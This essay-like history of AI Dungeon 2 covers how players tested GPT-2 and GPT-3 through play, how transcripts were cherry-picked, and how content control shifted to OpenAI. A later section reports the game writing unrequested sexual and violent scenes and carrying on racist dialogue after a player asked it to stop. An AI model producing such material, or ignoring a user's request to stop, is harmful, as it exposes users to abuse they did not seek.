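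Walton took a more favourable view, telling Harris that GPT-2 had learned "a model of the world". The two views are partly compatible, because GPT-2 could learn from millions of pages that people who get shot tend to die, and still fail to track whether a particular character had been shot. One player's session included a fight scene whose events were plausible individually but contradicted one another: the hero shot a priest called Father Féval dead, the priest dodged the bullets, and the hero then had to punch him several times before he fell down dead.

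Some developers saw this as a fault that other software could fix. In a discussion among game developers titled *AI getting into dungeon mastering, achieve kid level of dream logic*, one participant suggested combining GPT-2 with a system that stored information in some form other than plain text.

A few months earlier, Whitmore had told Digital Trends that his own game was creative "in a very basic way", because it rearranged pieces of old adventure games into new places but couldn't work out an intriguing plot. Few people claimed more for AI Dungeon 2. Walton himself told the programmers that its stories had no long-term plot or deep themes, and that he didn't expect it to replace good human writing. He hoped human authors would supply the main points of a game's story and let a model fill in minor details, such as what each guard says.

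### Testing the model on one's own sentences

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, most people could judge the full model only by samples that OpenAI had picked. Players of AI Dungeon 2 could type a sentence that nobody had tried before, so they knew that no one had selected the good replies for them.

Sotala (2020) writes in *GPT-3 space opera* that typing random ideas into the later GPT-3 version and getting a fitting reply much of the time felt "scary", and was quite different from reading other people's sessions. Sotala had also tried the game when it ran on GPT-2, and had found it amusing but very quickly incoherent.

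People could already try GPT-2 for themselves before AI Dungeon 2. Talk to Transformer, a website by Adam King, let visitors enter any text and have GPT-2 continue it, and King updated the site as OpenAI released larger models. GPT-2 Adventure was also open to everyone. It ran in Google Colab, as AI Dungeon 2 later did, and according to AI Weirdness, players could start it by clicking twice and waiting about two minutes.

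AI Dungeon 2 differed from GPT-2 Adventure partly in the quality of its replies, which were usually readable and related to the player's command. When Shane asked a giraffe for directions in GPT-2 Adventure, the game replied that the giraffe was "already outfitted with a visor". Most of her attempts to check what she was carrying failed, and the game answered one of them with "done".

Talk to Transformer only continued a piece of text, so it was less suited to testing whether the model could sustain a story. In AI Dungeon 2, each command depended on the replies before it, and players soon found out which earlier details the model had lost. The game also brought a large audience and gave people a reason to keep typing. Talk to Transformer stayed online, but most public experimenting with GPT-2 moved to AI Dungeon 2.

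AI Dungeon 2 was a flawed test of GPT-2 because players were using a fine-tuned model inside Walton's program and could not easily tell which of the two had caused a strange reply. The sentence "You Oh no!", for example, came from the program's rule for rewriting commands.

### Play as a form of evaluation

In 2020, humanities scholars at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that playing the game was a way to evaluate a language model. They began with the weaknesses of the usual methods. GLUE, a popular set of nine language tests, marks a model's answers right or wrong, but GPT-2 was best at open-ended writing. Other measures, such as BLEU, count the words that a model's output shares with reference texts. This can work for a translation, but there is no reference text for a story made up during play. Studying the code isn't enough either, because a model's behaviour depends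 mostly on parameters it learned in training.

The scholars argued that the game offered an alternative because it divided writing into single replies that a player could accept, undo or edit. To choose, players had to think about what they wanted from the text and whether the model had provided it. A large community was doing this together and recording the model's quirks on Reddit. The scholars called the activity "citizen NLP", after natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

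Some players gave the game the opening of OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In the game's version, an explorer massacred the herd. The players then tried to play as the last surviving unicorn, but the game kept treating them as human. In a later attempt, they used the "remember" command, which pins facts, to record that the player was a unicorn, and the model began to write plausibly about one.

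In another passage, the game described an American inventor as a man. When the scholars changed one pronoun from male to female, the model went on to call the inventor "she". This small experiment exposed an assumption in the text that many people would want to know about. But the program chose its words partly at random, so one session can't show how often it would have made the inventor a man. Measuring that would require running the same opening many times.

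Latitude added the "remember" command after the launch, but players had found a substitute within days. On every turn, the program gave the model a sentence containing the character's name, so one player entered the name "Quinn. You exist in a permanent state of dreaming, and you are", which made the whole story surreal. A Rock Paper Shotgun writer learned to begin commands with "attempt to", because the game otherwise skipped straight to success (*This AI text adventure generator lets you do anything you want*). Without reading any code, these players had worked out something true about how the model used its context. This is good evidence for the scholars' view that play can teach people how a language model behaves.

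The scholars' claim that players could also train the model is harder to defend. Editing a story changed the context for that session but not GPT-2's weights. Latitude might later use players' feedback to improve the game, but changing a pronoun did not make the model less likely to write the inventor in the next player's story as a man.

### The best transcripts

Most people who didn't play the game saw it through transcripts, and players tended to post their strangest or funniest ones. On Reddit, they tried to outdo one another. Readers therefore saw selected output, much as they had with OpenAI's samples, except that thousands of players were now choosing it.

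The "revert" command made the problem worse because it removed bad replies from the story. Suppose that seven replies in ten make sense, and that each reply's chance is independent of the others. The probability of eight good replies in a row is then:

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

If each reply had a 70% chance of being acceptable, only about one session in 17 would reach eight turns without a mistake. But a player who reverted every bad reply would get a flawless eight-turn transcript after an average of about 11 replies (8 ÷ 0.7). The scholars contrasted their line-by-line revisions with OpenAI's practice of choosing among finished samples, but both methods hide failures from the reader.

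People could also overstate how well the game had done in someone else's session. The scholars cited Robertson as having got the game to write fiction about itself, but according to The Verge, Robertson had tried this "unsuccessfully".

Some players posted failures in the launch-week discussion, including loops, frozen sessions and a story that broke down into the word "the". These reports show many of the ways the game could fail, but not how often it did, because nobody counted the sessions that went unreported.

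### Did the game simply agree with everything?

Some sceptics thought the players supplied most of the meaning themselves. One programmer wrote that chatbots whose ramblings make people feel slightly attached had existed for decades. Another thought the stories almost made sense only because people look for patterns where there is little information. This tendency is often called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot. Some users thought ELIZA understood them when it turned their statements into questions.

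The game tended to go along with players' commands. Robertson found that a player could type "rule the world" and then "retire peacefully", and do both. Shane had noticed something similar in GPT-2 Adventure. If she mentioned Harry Potter or a giraffe, the game responded as if they were there. She thought this happened because the model was trained on text written by people, which had not prepared it for questions about things that weren't present.

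But players did not always get what they wanted. One player typed "make the wizard god" 14 times in a row. The game produced a rambling story about orcs, a bright light and a hall of statues, which ended with the player waking from a dream about the wizard god. Another player ruled a city and issued increasingly harsh decrees. The citizens welcomed closed borders, but when the player took away the internet they rioted, and the troops sent to stop them lost most of their men.

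The replies also contained knowledge that the player had not supplied. Someone who named a character SpongeBob later met Mr. Krabs, SpongeBob's employer in the cartoon. ELIZA could not have introduced Mr. Krabs, because it worked mainly with the user's own words. The sceptics were right that it showed little when the game went along with a player's claim, since it would continue the story from a false claim as readily as from a true one. The details and consequences it added unprompted were better evidence of what GPT-2 had learned.

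### Sexual, violent and masked text

Some of those additions were unpleasant. One player chose to be a rogue and, without asking for it, ended up in a sexual scene with a drunk woman from a tavern, and afterwards hesitated to recommend the game to colleagues. Another told the character to look for two lost sisters in a forest. The game had the character find two frightened girls in a cave, chase them outside and kill them.

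Other players asked for offensive material and got it. When one told the game to scream a racial slur, it produced several turns of racist dialogue and stayed on the subject after the player typed "okay please stop now". The writer for Rock Paper Shotgun also attributed the game's "murky side" to training on the internet. Fine-tuning may also have contributed, because the model learned from the amateur stories what tends to follow an action in a game.

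The program replaced some words in its replies with asterisks. It probably used a list of banned words, because in Thomas the wizard's session it masked a crude verb but two sentences later left apparently another form of the same verb readable. Masking words did not change what happened in the stories. The description of the two girls' killing contained no word that the filter would have caught, and the racist dialogue was still clear with some of its words missing.

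Walton does not appear to have discussed offensive output publicly at the launch. His posts from that week promoted the freedom to do anything, and his January interview with Harris did not cover it. In 2021, he said in the Utah Business article *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* that the amount of explicit content was "not something we expected", though the use of asterisks to mask swear words suggests that he had at least expected swearing. He explained that the makers of an ordinary game start with nothing and program each possibility, whereas with AI everything is possible at first and they have to add limits.

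### What OpenAI could control

The scholars from Santa Barbara presented the mention of AI Dungeon in OpenAI's November 2019 report as recognition of AI Dungeon 2, the game they were studying. But the report came out a month before that game, so OpenAI could only have been approving of the first AI Dungeon, in which players chose from a menu of actions instead of typing any sentence they wanted.

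By the time AI Dungeon 2 appeared, OpenAI had no practical way to restrict it. Walton had his own copy of the model, which ran without any connection to OpenAI, so OpenAI did not receive the players' text and could not switch the model off or add a filter. Even if Walton had agreed to change the game, players could have kept using the copies they had already downloaded. The press did not always notice that OpenAI had released the full model. Rock Paper Shotgun still described GPT-2 as a system whose full research OpenAI refused to share for fear of fake news, although the game depended on that release.

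Unlike the game's earlier model, GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's own computers, and Latitude's program sent each player's text there and received a reply. OpenAI could set conditions for this service and withdraw it. In April 2021, it told Latitude that some of the game's content broke its terms, and Latitude began testing a filter against sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some decisions about content were difficult, "but not this one".

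The filter was crude enough to flag phrases as innocent as "eight-year-old laptop", and Latitude could review flagged stories even if the player had kept them private. Many players were furious, and the game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business.

OpenAI also had no control over models made by others. A new service called NovelAI promised disappointed players an alternative based on GPT-Neo, which, like GPT-2, anyone could download. More than 6,000 people joined NovelAI's chat server within days, before the service had reached its first test version.
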